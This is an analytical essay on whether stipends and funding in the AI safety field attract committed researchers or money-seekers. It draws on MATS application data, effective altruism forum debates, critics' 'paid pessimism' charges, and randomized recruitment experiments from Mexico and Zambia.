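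These are participants rather than applicants, and the camp can take more people whenever more researchers offer to lead projects. Money could also have drawn some of the extra people if the camp paid higher stipends in 2024 than in 2020. It can hardly have planned to pay much, though. The organizers proposed yearly budgets between $60,000 and $300,000, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants a year. The lowest budget would therefore have provided $600 per participant, which also had to cover the staff.

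MATS has the longest series of application counts. It received 429 applications for winter 2023–24, the first cohort at the reduced rate. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts completed applications for the next five cohorts. The table compares each cohort with the one in the same season a year earlier, because more people apply for summer, when most students are free, than for winter.

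| Cohort | Applications | Change from the same season a year earlier | Fellows | Applications per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | – | 63 | 6.8 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | +105% | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% | 98 | 14.8 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% | 120 | 18.4 |

MATS confirms the number of fellows on its website, in *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. The number of applications for summer 2026 is less certain because it comes from the analysis of the applicant pool, an unsigned document that is not on MATS's website and contains at least one mistake. But the analysis gives separate counts for each cohort, and its figure of about 120 offers agrees with what MATS has published.

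The MATS stipend hardly changed over this period. For a 40-hour week, it came to about $31 an hour in summer 2026, compared with $30 in winter 2023–24, and inflation will have made it worth somewhat less. Applications still rose fivefold, or threefold between winters alone, so a higher stipend can't explain the growth.

The series starts after the cut from $40 to $30, so it can't be used to estimate how many people the cut put off. The first and last counts also aren't quite comparable. In winter 2023–24, applicants had to satisfy individual mentors, one of whom asked them to spend about ten hours on a small research problem. By summer 2026, they started with a general application and chose mentors to apply to only if they passed the early stages. An easier first step leads more people to complete applications, including some with only a mild interest.

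Applicants' education may be better evidence of their motives than the number of applicants is. The share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, although the analysis concludes that applicants were becoming less credentialed. Someone with a doctorate in computer science can usually earn well over $30 an hour, so she is unlikely to apply because of the stipend, though a PhD student might find it generous. The recorded doctoral share then drops to 8% for summer 2026, but the education levels for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing records probably explain more of the drop than any real decline in doctoral applicants.

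### What scholars were short of by the end

At the start and end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its scholars about the obstacles to a successful career in AI safety research. Most obstacles, including a lack of mentors and collaborators, shrank over the program. Funding became a bigger obstacle, though it had become a smaller one for the previous summer's cohort.

MATS thought that fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight after the winter program. It also pointed out that scholars had just received a grant when they first answered the question, so they were not thinking much about money. By the end of the program, the grant was running out. This does not necessarily mean that the field had less money for them than three months earlier.

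Scholars also became more confident about submitting grant proposals, with 69% feeling unconfident at the start and 82% feeling confident by the end. Forty-two of them applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their research in the program's extension, and 30 (71%) succeeded. This was well above the 50% success rate the fund reported for all the applications it had considered seriously between January 2022 and April 2023. In August 2023, Habryka said that a large number of the previous summer's scholars had applied to continue their research. He described their applications as urgent and better than usual, but said the fund did not have enough money for them.

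Scholars who were already convinced and lacked only a salary would have listed funding as an obstacle and applied for the extension, but so would scholars who had come for the money. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether programs pay people who are already convinced. To tell the two groups apart, one would have to look at what the 12 unsuccessful applicants did next. If most found another way to do safety research, perhaps in the evenings or on savings, that would be good evidence of conviction. If most went back to unrelated software jobs, that would be weaker evidence of indifference, since people who were convinced would also need an income.

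### Who left, and who stayed

Holton and Yagudin surveyed former participants in AI Safety Camp and received 24 replies. Seventeen respondents worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, one still hoped to work in the field, and one had left it for various reasons. That is very few departures for a period that included the collapse of FTX, but only about 10% of former participants replied, and people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it.

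To get around this problem, the two evaluators also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had replied. Twenty-one had published their first research on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. About two thirds of the 101 had written something about AI or its safety, counting forum posts.

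Publication records show who entered the field more reliably than who left it. A researcher who published in 2021 and quit in 2023 still has a publication. A participant who never published may have run out of money, lost interest, or taken a policy job that doesn't involve publishing. Holton and Yagudin suggested investigating whether the participants who did not go into AI safety lacked interest or "miss[ed] a critical funding source".

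The individual cases reflect a lack of money more than a loss of concern about AI. Kettnaker left Cambridge because he could not afford to stay. The head of AI Safety Support gave up one project because of exhaustion and lack of funds, then took on another in the same field. The Atlas staff closed a program for school students and looked for work on AI safety. None of them said that the end of a grant had made them less worried about AI, but people who quietly stopped worrying would be hard to find.

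### ChatGPT and everything else that changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The timing makes it hard to measure the effect of the lost funding. Over the next few months, millions of people tried the chatbot, and newspapers began to report warnings about human extinction. A student who had never heard of AI safety in 2022 might well have applied to a program in 2023, whatever it paid.

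The surge of interest could have hidden a loss of applicants. For example, a program might attract 400 applicants in an ordinary year. If ChatGPT tripled the number of people interested, to 1,200, and a lower stipend put off 30% of them, the program would lose 360 applicants but still receive 840 applications. Because that is more than twice the usual number, its organizers could easily conclude that pay makes no difference.

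BlueDot is a useful comparison because its online courses generally pay participants nothing, so ChatGPT should have affected its applications but a stipend cut could not. Kidd estimated that applications to BlueDot were growing several times as fast as those to MATS. Interest in the field can therefore grow very quickly without stipends. But an online course takes a few hours a week, and people may be much more sensitive to pay when they have to give up a job.

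MATS also became more attractive for reasons other than pay. It had 23 mentors in winter 2023–24, 57 in summer 2025 and 100 in summer 2026, including researchers from Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also had hundreds of alumni working in the field. Someone who would not have crossed the Atlantic for an obscure summer program in 2022 might do so for a well-known one, even for lower pay.

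The fraud charges against FTX's founder, who had been the most prominent donor in EA, embarrassed the movement and should have discouraged applications. Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, reviewed a grant for work on American regulation and judged that ties to EA had gone from a mild advantage in 2022 to a moderate liability in 2023. The grantee still thought them an advantage. If Zhang was right and the same was true among students, applications rose despite some damage to the reputation of the people running the programs.

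Career prospects did not contract in the way stipends did. AI companies were expanding throughout these years, and a student who cared only about money could reasonably have ignored a cut of $10 an hour at MATS if the program improved her chance of a job at one of them. The rise in applications is therefore evidence against generous stipends being the main draw, but hardly any evidence against job prospects being the main draw.

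This also limits what the contraction can show about conversion. People kept applying after programs cut their stipends, so MATS did not need to pay $40 an hour to fill its places, and the field's growth did not depend on the generous funding of 2022. But application numbers from research fellowships are little evidence of whether a $500 payment had ever brought doubtful students into a reading group, or whether the readings had then persuaded them, because those students were a different set of people.

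### The money comes back

By 2026 the shortage had more or less reversed. The Long-Term Future Fund closed that year for reasons other than a lack of money. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund had few rivals when it began in 2017, and that other grantmakers have since set up large programs for technical research, policy, recruitment and career changes. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable, and they found grants to individuals legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

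The announcement describes "significant interest" among funders in how to distribute billions of dollars from the employees of AI companies, many of whom own shares that have become very valuable. Coefficient Giving was also committing far more to the field than it had two years earlier. Some at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that having more people read applications would solve the problem. The announcement says it is more important for the field to notice neglected ideas and act on them quickly, and expresses concern that full-time grantmakers have little chance to learn from doing the work themselves.

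Habryka has started a platform called Lightcone Commons to distribute some of the new money. Individuals can apply, and evaluators rank the proposed projects. Each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and when several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round is expected to pay out between $15 million and $25 million, from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, with further rounds about every three months. A single round could distribute around half of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in total.

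The Long-Term Future Fund is sending most of its remaining $3.7 million or so the same way. About a quarter will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which will accept applications at any time and make small grants to individuals and new organizations. A student in Kettnaker's position would have more funders to apply to than he had in January 2023.

The newer donations from AI company employees depend on the value of AI companies, just as the Future Fund depended on the value of a cryptocurrency business. If AI company shares fell sharply, the donors would have less to give while the companies were hiring fewer people. Stipends and career prospects would then shrink together, which did not happen in 2022. That would make it much easier to see how many people had joined for either reason.

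MATS is raising its monthly stipend by 28% for the cohort that starts in January 2027, which will provide a smaller but earlier test. If the higher stipend mainly allows people who are already convinced to apply, applications should rise and the average score for theory-of-change alignment should stay about where it was in summer 2026. If it attracts people who care mostly about the pay, the average score should fall, unless those applicants have learned what to write to score well.

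## What insiders and critics have argued

While funding was still plentiful, people in EA were already arguing about how it affected their beliefs. Outsiders later made the harsher complaint that funders were paying for pessimism. Nearly everyone based their arguments on people they had met and on general ideas about incentives.

### The freshman with a free book

In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, published seven months before FTX collapsed, Rosenfeld (2022) described a college freshman who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to EA, and becomes curious about *longtermism*, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. EA organizations will pay the student to build a longtermist group at the university and cover flights to conferences. Rosenfeld asked how much time such a student would spend examining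 longtermism's central claims, and how likely they would be to walk away if they weren't quite sure.

A student who promoted longtermism would usually also be promoting belief in AI risk, though people can hold either view without the other. For example, someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can fear it without having a theory about future generations.

A few years earlier, joining EA usually meant promising to give away a lot of money, so people who joined had probably thought hard about it. Once joining brought free travel and a salary, it was weaker evidence of conviction. Rosenfeld worried about motivated reasoning, the tendency to find good arguments for whatever suits us, though he did not accuse the freshman of lying. He compared it to friends in finance who told him they worked at Goldman Sachs to improve the world. He thought mistakes would be especially hard to notice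 in longtermism, which had the most money of any part of EA, the most complicated philosophy and the weakest feedback. A trial can show people that they are wrong about malaria nets, but they may never find out if they are wrong about extinction.

His main evidence was that he had spoken to several organizers who "aren't convinced of longtermism but default to following the money nevertheless." This supports a somewhat different conclusion from the one about the freshman. If pay had clouded these organizers' judgment, they would have been convinced, but they did the work for the money and kept their doubts. They may still have helped to recruit believers, because they presumably went on to run events and reading groups for other students.

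A commenter objected that the post relied on anecdotes and called for a proper survey. The objection is fair, since Rosenfeld did not say how many organizers he had spoken to in all, and several doubters would be alarming out of ten but not out of 200. However, he had little reason to exaggerate, because he thought that most of the spending was probably worth it and that longtermist careers were among the most useful available.

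Another commenter under Rosenfeld's post said they were choosing among internships in mental health, existential risk and global health, one of which paid £11,000 more than their other options. They wanted to choose by impact but found the money hard to ignore. Someone replied that they shouldn't ignore it, because the pay reflected how important donors thought the organization was. A third commenter added that pay was a good guide to importance only for someone who trusted a few big grantmakers.

 

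In an ordinary labor market, a salary reflects what many employers will pay, but in AI safety a few foundations set it. A student who takes AI risk more seriously because the work pays well is therefore deferring to those foundations' judgment. The money leads people to the right problem if the foundations are right, but if they are wrong, they will be paying most of the people best placed to notice.

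### What frugality used to show

Like MacAskill, Rosenfeld worried that lavish spending would look bad and put off idealistic newcomers. Most replies addressed this worry. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, had the opposite reaction when he first got involved in EA. He saw the movement hesitate to pay for retreats, student groups and good salaries even where the benefits seemed to exceed the costs, and took this as a sign that many members were acting out an idea of altruism without thinking it through. He would have been more convinced that EA was "the real deal" if it had been more willing to spend.

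Ryan Carey added that EA's past frugality had kept away people who dislike frugality, so such people must be more common outside the movement than inside. Ben West said that when he was hiring, more candidates asked why such important work didn't pay far above the market rate than asked why the salary was so high. His candidates had already applied, though, so he would not have heard from anyone the pay had deterred.

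These replies make it plausible that generous spending attracts some sincere people. They do not resolve the concern about the freshman, because a student impressed by the spending can still be too quick to accept the funders' views.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Rosenfeld that EA had used frugality as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, and that the signal no longer worked. Economists call this kind of signal *costly*. It conveys information because insincere people won't make the sacrifice it requires.

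Todd did not entirely regret the loss, because frugality had led people to waste time on small savings and burn out from guilt, and had excluded people with dependents or without family money. He suggested looking for other signals, such as "nerding out" about doing good, focusing intensely on the top priority, taking on unconventional projects that might well fail, and giving away at least 10% of one's income.

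Most of these are easier to fake than frugality once there are jobs for people who display them. Enthusiastic talk about AI risk requires no sacrifice, and one commenter attributed about half of the nerding out they saw around Berkeley to an intellectual aesthetic. Giving away 10% of one's income does cost money, but a higher salary can more than make up for it. Someone who takes an $80,000 job at an EA organization instead of a $60,000 job elsewhere, and gives away 10%, is $12,000 ahead before tax.

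Another commenter trusted the typical new organizer less than the earlier ones, some of whom had worked long hours unpaid. The commenter said that most organizers they knew would not do the job for minimum wage, even if they thought it was the most useful thing they could do. The director of EA Germany answered that organizing paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere. They could both be right, since a job can pay less than the alternatives and still well above the minimum wage.

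One commenter on Rosenfeld's post said that the first EA event they attended offered free wine and a donation to charity for each person who came. The commenter went for the donation and brought a friend who went for the wine. By 2022, only the commenter was still involved.

### The Harvard retreat

In response to the call for a survey, Trevor Levin shared results from an all-expenses-paid retreat that Harvard's EA group had held that spring. In an anonymous survey, participants rated how uncomfortable the spending made them on a scale from 1 to 10. The 18 respondents gave an average of 3.1 and a median of 3, and the most common answer was 1. None of them mentioned money when asked what they thought of the retreat or what the organizers should improve.

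One person gave a 9 but praised the retreat's "meticulous planning" and suggested adding daily rapid tests for Covid, which would have raised the cost. Another commenter wondered whether this person had read the scale backwards. Levin thought this was possible, perhaps more likely than not. If so, the 9 should have been a 2, and the average would fall to about 2.7.

The larger problem, as Levin said himself, is that he could survey only people who had accepted a free retreat. Students who disliked the idea had probably stayed at home. The survey also asked about discomfort with how the spending looked, but a free weekend could have impaired someone's judgment without making them uncomfortable. Participants said the retreat had made them want to be part of the EA community, with an average score of 8.3 out of 10, but this could have been because of the arguments, the company or the hospitality.

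### People who only pretend to agree

One concern is that money could lead a freshman to believe in the cause that pays. Some people in effective altruism (EA) worried more about those who would take the money without ever believing in the cause. Rosenfeld had heard people discuss whether it was worth "pretending" to be an EA for a free trip, though he wasn't sure whether they were joking.

A few pretenders might do harm out of proportion to their share of the money. They can spend all their effort on winning grants and influence, while sincere people spend most of theirs on the work. They also prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and have good reason to mislead funders about their results. If half of a field's grants went to pretenders, the field could lose much more than half of its value, because funders would no longer know which projects worked.

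There are good reasons to doubt that things would go that far. Funders usually want to see results before giving a second grant, and someone good at deceiving donors could probably make more money elsewhere. One commenter replied to Rosenfeld that a project plan good enough for EA funders would be hard to fake, so cheating was probably rare and worth tolerating in order to fund risky projects. Adam Gleave, who later co-founded the safety nonprofit FAR AI, wanted funders to vet people carefully to avoid encouraging anyone to pretend to be a longtermist.

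These safeguards work better for large grants than for student stipends, since joining a reading group doesn't require a project plan. Paying stipends only on completion gives some protection, as it did at ML Safety Scholars against the students who had apparently planned to copy all their work.

A student who only pretends to worry about AI will claim to be worried on an application form but may deny it in an anonymous survey. A convert, who really is worried, will give the same answer in both. The pretender has no reason to keep up the act once the money stops, whereas the convert may turn down a well-paid capabilities job ten years later.

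The organizers Rosenfeld met didn't believe in longtermism, but they weren't quite pretending to, since he presumably learned of their doubts from them. A person can honestly do paid work for a cause without believing in it. But someone who spends a year explaining longtermism to other students might come to accept it, and the pay would then have led to their conversion.

### Whether to pay people for reading

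*We should be paying Intro Fellows*, apparently written around the end of 2021, argues for stipends in student groups' introductory fellowships. The writer ran such a program, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had declined to fund stipends for it.

One argument for stipends was that they would let students join who could not otherwise spare the time from paid work. An organizer from Georgia Tech replied that no sum a group could give everyone would let anyone meaningfully cut their other work. This seems too pessimistic, since the $250 mentioned in the post would replace about 17 hours of work at $15 an hour, and an eight-week group takes about 24 hours if the readings take two hours a week. But most students at a well-known university don't need the money, and the organizer's alternative, a simple application for anyone who could use it, would help the others at lower cost. The post's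 writer was also surer about paying students who faced a financial barrier than about paying everyone.

Another argument for paying participants was prestige. "Fellowship" suggests a paid award like the Fulbright, and the writer had hesitated to join Stanford's fellowship because it seemed odd that it was unpaid. One student said their family would take the program more seriously if it paid. Several commenters replied that the name was the problem and that groups should call the program a seminar. Some groups had already done so.

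The writer also expected a stipend to make students work harder and finish the program, while acknowledging evidence that financial incentives generally don't raise college completion rates. An organizer of the paid program at Penn thought that paying students to finish would do harm if it worked. Groups often ended up with one engaged student and three to five who clearly weren't, and the organizer would have liked to tell the others after two or three weeks that they could stop coming. A stipend for finishing would keep them there out of obligation and make the discussions duller for everyone. At $500, the organizer worried about this more than about students coming for the money, but at $5,000 the reverse would have been true.

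Yet a stipend that keeps doubtful students attending is also the kind most likely to lead some of them to change their minds. A student who would have left in week two instead hears another six weeks of arguments, often including some about AI. She may be persuaded, or she may remain unconvinced and collect her $500. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how often either happened.

The writer thought it was fairly easy to avoid seeming to pay for converts. A good facilitator could thank students for criticizing EA and present its ideas as ones they were free to accept or reject. But the writer admitted that this did not address how the stipend would look to students' friends and families. A commenter who found Penn's stipend odd imagined applicants asking, "Are you sure EA isn't a cult??" and then noted that people generally pay cults rather than get paid by them.

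On cost, *We should be paying Intro Fellows* cites a survey in which EA organizations said how much funding they would have given up to keep their most recent hire. The median answer was $77,000 to $307,000 a year. At the lower figure, one extra hire for one year would be worth as much as 308 stipends of $250. But if 308 students take the stipend and five later work for EA organizations, the stipends have paid for themselves only if at least one of the five would not have done so without the stipend.

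By January 18, 2023, the writer had reversed their position and added a note saying that groups should not pay introductory fellows. They partly credited the comments for the change. The note appeared two months after FTX collapsed, but the writer had changed their mind "a while ago", so the shortage of money may have had little influence.

### The missing report from Penn

Several people in this discussion were waiting for Penn EA to report on its $500 stipends. The Penn organizer said the group planned to write a reflection soon, but none seems to have appeared.

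The group's later history may explain why. *Penn EA Residency Takeaways* (Kwa, 2021) describes how two students from California helped revive it in September 2021. By November it had six organizers and about 30 people in its introductory program, so the stipends would have cost about $15,000 if everyone finished. The following year, Kwa wrote in a comment that there was "basically no Penn EA group right now". Three of the organizers had dropped out of Penn, two of them to look for talented people for the wider movement. One of the two was apparently the organizer who had mentioned the write-up. A local EA member added that the omicron wave of Covid had ended the weekly dinners.

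These organizers, at least, seem to have been sincere, since leaving a university like Penn for a cause means giving up a lot. Their leaving isn't evidence either way about the sincerity of the 30 people in the introductory program, whom the stipend was meant to attract.

A report on them would have been useful but hard to interpret, because the group had only just restarted and had no recent unpaid cohort for comparison. The visiting students had also recruited heavily. They collected about 900 email addresses, mostly at a table in busy parts of the campus, and held about 20 long conversations with likely organizers and members. Kwa found Penn students unusually receptive and was not sure why. He suggested an entrepreneurial mindset, open career plans or a lack of enthusiasm for consulting and technology jobs. He did not mention the stipend, though it could have helped.

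The Penn group is active again. Penn Clubs' *Effective Altruism at Penn* listed a February 27, 2026 application deadline for an introductory fellowship, so a report comparing paid and unpaid cohorts might still be possible if anyone has kept the 2021 records.

### The charge of paid pessimism

Outside EA, the best-known version of the complaint comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In June 2023 he published what Guzman (2023) called a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. It argues that AI will probably save the world and that fear of it is a moral panic.

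In his essay on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen borrows an idea from economics about Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely believed that banning alcohol would improve society, while "bootleggers" wanted the ban because they profited from illegal sales. He counts many people who warn about AI as bootleggers, including those who receive salaries or grants from universities, think tanks and activist groups. AI safety experts and risk researchers, he writes, "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

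Andreessen's charge could mean that AI safety researchers don't believe what they say, that the money led them to believe it, or that donors hired people who already did. In the last case, the money wouldn't have changed their beliefs. A cancer researcher gets paid to treat cancer as a serious problem, and few people would call that corrupt. Andreessen offers no evidence about what safety researchers thought before anyone paid them, and many MATS scholars, at least, were already interested in the problem.

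Andreessen also calls concern about AI risk a cult, with wealthy donors who until recently included Bankman-Fried. This fits badly with the charge of cynicism, since people in cults usually believe what they say. Both could be true of different people, but then a grant alone wouldn't show which description fits its recipient. He attributes another motive, unrelated to grants, to people who warn about AI while building it. He says they are claiming credit for the importance of their own work.

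A common reply is that many safety researchers could earn more by working on capabilities. This is a good answer for an engineer at a nonprofit who has turned down a much higher salary at an AI company. It works poorly for safety teams inside those companies, because their members earn about as much as people on other teams. It also doesn't cover people who have no such offer, such as a philosophy graduate whose best alternative is a temporary teaching job, and it says little about students, who may accept a belief long before they have job offers to compare.

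Another reply is that optimists have financial interests too. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, invests in AI companies and stands to lose money if governments restrict them. In 2025, it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favor lighter regulation of AI. Readers who discount a researcher's warnings because of her grant should also discount Andreessen's reassurance because of his investments.

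The most basic reply is that a belief can be true regardless of who paid for it. Andreessen partly agrees. He writes in the a16z essay that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he offers arguments of his own, such as that AI is not alive and therefore doesn't want anything. Readers can judge that argument and the replies to it without knowing what anyone is paid.

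Pay can still matter when people rely on experts' word, as most of the public must. Suppose an expert with no financial interest has an 80% chance of warning about AI if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Her warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise a listener's estimate of the danger from, say, 20% to 50%. Now suppose a grant raises those chances to 90% and 60%. Her warning is then only one and a half times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise the same listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%. It is reasonable to give paid testimony less weight in this way, without treating it as evidence that AI is safe.

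The same reasoning applies when many experts agree. If one funder chose them all partly for their views, their warnings are not independent judgments, and a listener may learn little more from them than what the funder thinks. Selection alone can therefore make a consensus look stronger than it is, even if every expert is sincere.

Critics have since moved the charge from researchers to companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. On this theory, strict rules help the company because they burden smaller rivals more. But Anthropic also sells AI and needs customers and investors to trust it, so it has financial reasons to downplay the danger as well as to emphasize it. Its stipends and jobs might attract people who don't care about either side of that argument.

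### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two of the largest funders have offered money to people who argued against their views, which they would hardly have done if they only wanted to pay for agreement. In September 2022, for example, the Future Fund announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. One of these views was that, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that losing control of it would lead to an existential catastrophe. FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prizes.

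Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six entries, including two top prizes of $50,000 each. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many in the field believed. One top-prize winner used interest rates to argue that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years. Another winner estimated a chance of under 1% that deceptive alignment would arise by default.

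These contests count against the crudest form of Andreessen's charge, since a funder that wanted only alarm would have no reason to reward such entries. They also let skeptics earn money from the same foundations that paid believers. Rosenfeld had called paying for criticism a "great start", but warned that people who lived on EA grants might still find it hard to criticize the movement. Attacking the views of people who fund you can feel like a betrayal, even if they asked for the criticism.

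But the contests rewarded persuasive arguments, not just dissent. An entrant could also have won the Future Fund's money by convincing it that the danger was greater than it thought. The prizes were also small compared with the money for people who agreed with the funders. Open Philanthropy's prizes were about 0.3% of what it had spent on AI safety in 2022. If 100 people entered, the average entrant got $2,250, half of what ML Safety Scholars paid for a summer, and most got nothing.

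A believer could hope to go from a reading group to a fellowship and then to a job, but the contests offered skeptics no similar career path because they might never run again. They also favored people who already had a detailed objection and the time to write it up. A freshman with vague doubts about longtermism had little chance of winning either contest, but could still have been paid to run a student group.

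## Experiments on whether pay and career prospects change who applies

None of the AI safety programs described so far assigned stipends at random. Other things changed when MATS changed its stipend, so nobody can say how many applicants the money attracted, or which ones. Economists have used random assignment to study a similar problem in public services. Governments want health workers who care about their patients, and may worry that better pay or career prospects will attract people who don't.

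### How pay and a sense of mission combine

The standard way to think about this is a model that Besley and Ghatak set out in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). A worker chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into a project, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *e* is also the chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. The employer pays a fixed wage *w*, plus a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. Someone who cares about the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth θ from success. The worker can therefore expect:

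*w* + *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2

The job is worth most to the worker when effort *e* = *b* + θ, so people who care more work harder for the same pay. At that effort, the job is worth *w* + (*b* + θ)²/2 to the worker, who takes it if their best alternative is worth less.

AI safety stipends are mostly fixed payments, so *b* is zero and the mission adds θ²/2. A person joins if the stipend plus the value they place on the mission exceeds the value of their best alternative. The lowest stipend they would accept is therefore the value of the alternative minus the value of the mission, or zero if the mission is worth more to them than the alternative. The value they place on the mission can depend on more than their belief about AI risk, since they might also find the work interesting.

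Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone is equally able, but *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) lets ability vary. Able people usually have better alternatives, so those who apply for a modestly paid job probably care about it a lot. Higher pay then attracts both people with ordinary alternatives who care little about the mission and people who care a great deal but previously couldn't justify turning down a much better alternative.

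### An example with 600 students

Suppose 600 students might apply to a summer program, and 100 of them are unusually able. The able students could earn $20,000 elsewhere that summer, and the others $8,000. In both groups, 60% are indifferent to the mission, 30% are interested enough to give up $6,000 for it, and 10% are committed enough to give up $12,000.

| Students | Number | Best alternative | Value of the mission | Minimum acceptable stipend |
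|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, indifferent | 300 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Ordinary, interested | 150 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Ordinary, committed | 50 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Able, indifferent | 60 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Able, interested | 30 | $20,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Able, committed | 10 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The program has ten places and admits the most able applicants, breaking ties at random. The next table gives the results for three possible stipends.

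| Stipend | Applicants | Share of applicants who are committed | Committed students among the ten admitted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 200 | 25% | 2.5 |
| $10,000 | 510 | 12% | 10 |
| $25,000 | 600 | 10% | 1 |

Raising the stipend from $5,000 to $10,000 brings in 300 students who are indifferent to the mission and halves the share of applicants who are committed. But it also brings in the ten able, committed students, who take all the places. At $25,000, the able but indifferent students also apply and get most of the places.

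The number of places also matters. If the program had 100 places, raising the stipend from $5,000 to $10,000 would lower the average number of committed participants from 25 to 19, because most of the extra places would go to ordinary students. These figures exaggerate the changes, because people don't fall into such neat groups and many programs select for motivation as well as ability.

Comparing programs that pay different amounts is a poor way to look for these effects. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a bigger bonus makes any given worker try harder. Yet across mission-driven organizations whose workers have equally good alternatives, those that pay bigger bonuses get less effort, because their workers care less about the mission and need the bonus to motivate them. Similarly, if AI Safety Camp's participants turned out to be more committed than those at a better-paid fellowship, the difference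 in commitment might have caused the difference in stipends, rather than the reverse.

### Higher salaries in Mexico

In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly assigned the salaries announced at different recruitment sites during a drive to fill public-sector jobs in Mexico. Applicants took exams measuring intelligence, personality and motivation, and a second random draw determined the job offers. The sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials.

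The higher salary attracted more able applicants, who were also more inclined towards public-sector work. In their working paper, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) found no evidence that better pay attracted less motivated people. However, they measured motivation with an exam that helped decide who got the job, and applicants for the better-paid posts had more reason to make a good impression. The result for ability is more reliable, because a high IQ is much harder to fake than an interest in public service.

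People were also more likely to accept an offer if it paid more. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated a labor supply elasticity of about 2, which means that raising the wage by 1% brings in about 2% more workers. At that elasticity, a 25% pay cut like the one MATS made in 2023 would reduce the number of people willing to come by about 44%. The MATS alumni survey suggested a loss of only 15%, which was probably too low. But 44% could easily be too high, because a fellowship offers mentors and contacts that an ordinary government job does not.

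Candidates in Mexico were much less likely to accept jobs that were far away or in municipalities with worse conditions, and a higher salary partly offset this. Similarly, a stipend might matter more to a fellow who has to move to Berkeley than to one who already lives there, regardless of their views on AI.

### Career prospects in Zambia

In 2010 the Zambian government set out to hire two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. It made them civil servants who could later train as nurses or clinical officers, hoping to attract people with strong technical skills. Officials feared that this would put off people who mainly wanted to help their neighbors.

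Ashraf and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting the country's 48 participating districts in half. Recruitment posters promised skills that would "boost your career" in one half and asked "Want to serve your community?" in the other. Neither poster gave a salary, so the experiment tested the effect of career prospects, not pay.

Of 2,457 applicants, 1,585 met the requirements and came to an interview, where they filled out a questionnaire. In the part that measured *prosociality*, or concern for others, applicants said whether they expected to stay in the community and how much they saw their interests as overlapping with the community's.

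| | Career posters | Community posters |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants interviewed per health post | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Applicants' average exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Applicants aiming for a higher medical post | 25% | 19% |
| Applicants' average prosociality | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Selected workers' average exam score | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Selected workers aiming for a higher medical post | 36% | 25% |
| Selected workers' average prosociality | 2.55 | 2.55 |

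The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. These applicants also seemed less prosocial on average, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. The gap disappeared among the workers the local selection panels chose.

Ashraf and colleagues' explanation for this is similar to the example with 600 students. The panels selected about one in five of the people they interviewed, and gave most weight to skill. An applicant with no particular strengths had a 9% chance of selection. Being among the top three in exam scores added 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the top three in prosociality added only 3 to 7. The applicants with the best exam scores were about equally prosocial under both posters. The difference in prosociality was among applicants with lower scores, whom the panels mostly rejected. However, the estimates for each rank are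 imprecise, so the data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

The workers then trained together for a year, and all of them learned about the same opportunities for promotion. To check that this had evened out their views of the job, Ashraf and colleagues asked each worker, on arrival and again after the training, to divide 50 beans among cards naming benefits of the job. On arrival, those who had seen the career posters gave 38% more weight to career opportunities than the others did. After the training, the two groups' answers no longer differed significantly. Any later difference in their work should therefore have come mostly from who had applied rather than from what they had been promised.

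Workers recruited with the career posters averaged 94 more household visits over 18 months than the other group, which averaged 319, and were no more likely to quit. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. Differences in exam scores and other measured traits explained less than half of the gap in visits. The posters seem to have attracted people with useful qualities that a recruiter could not have found from test results.

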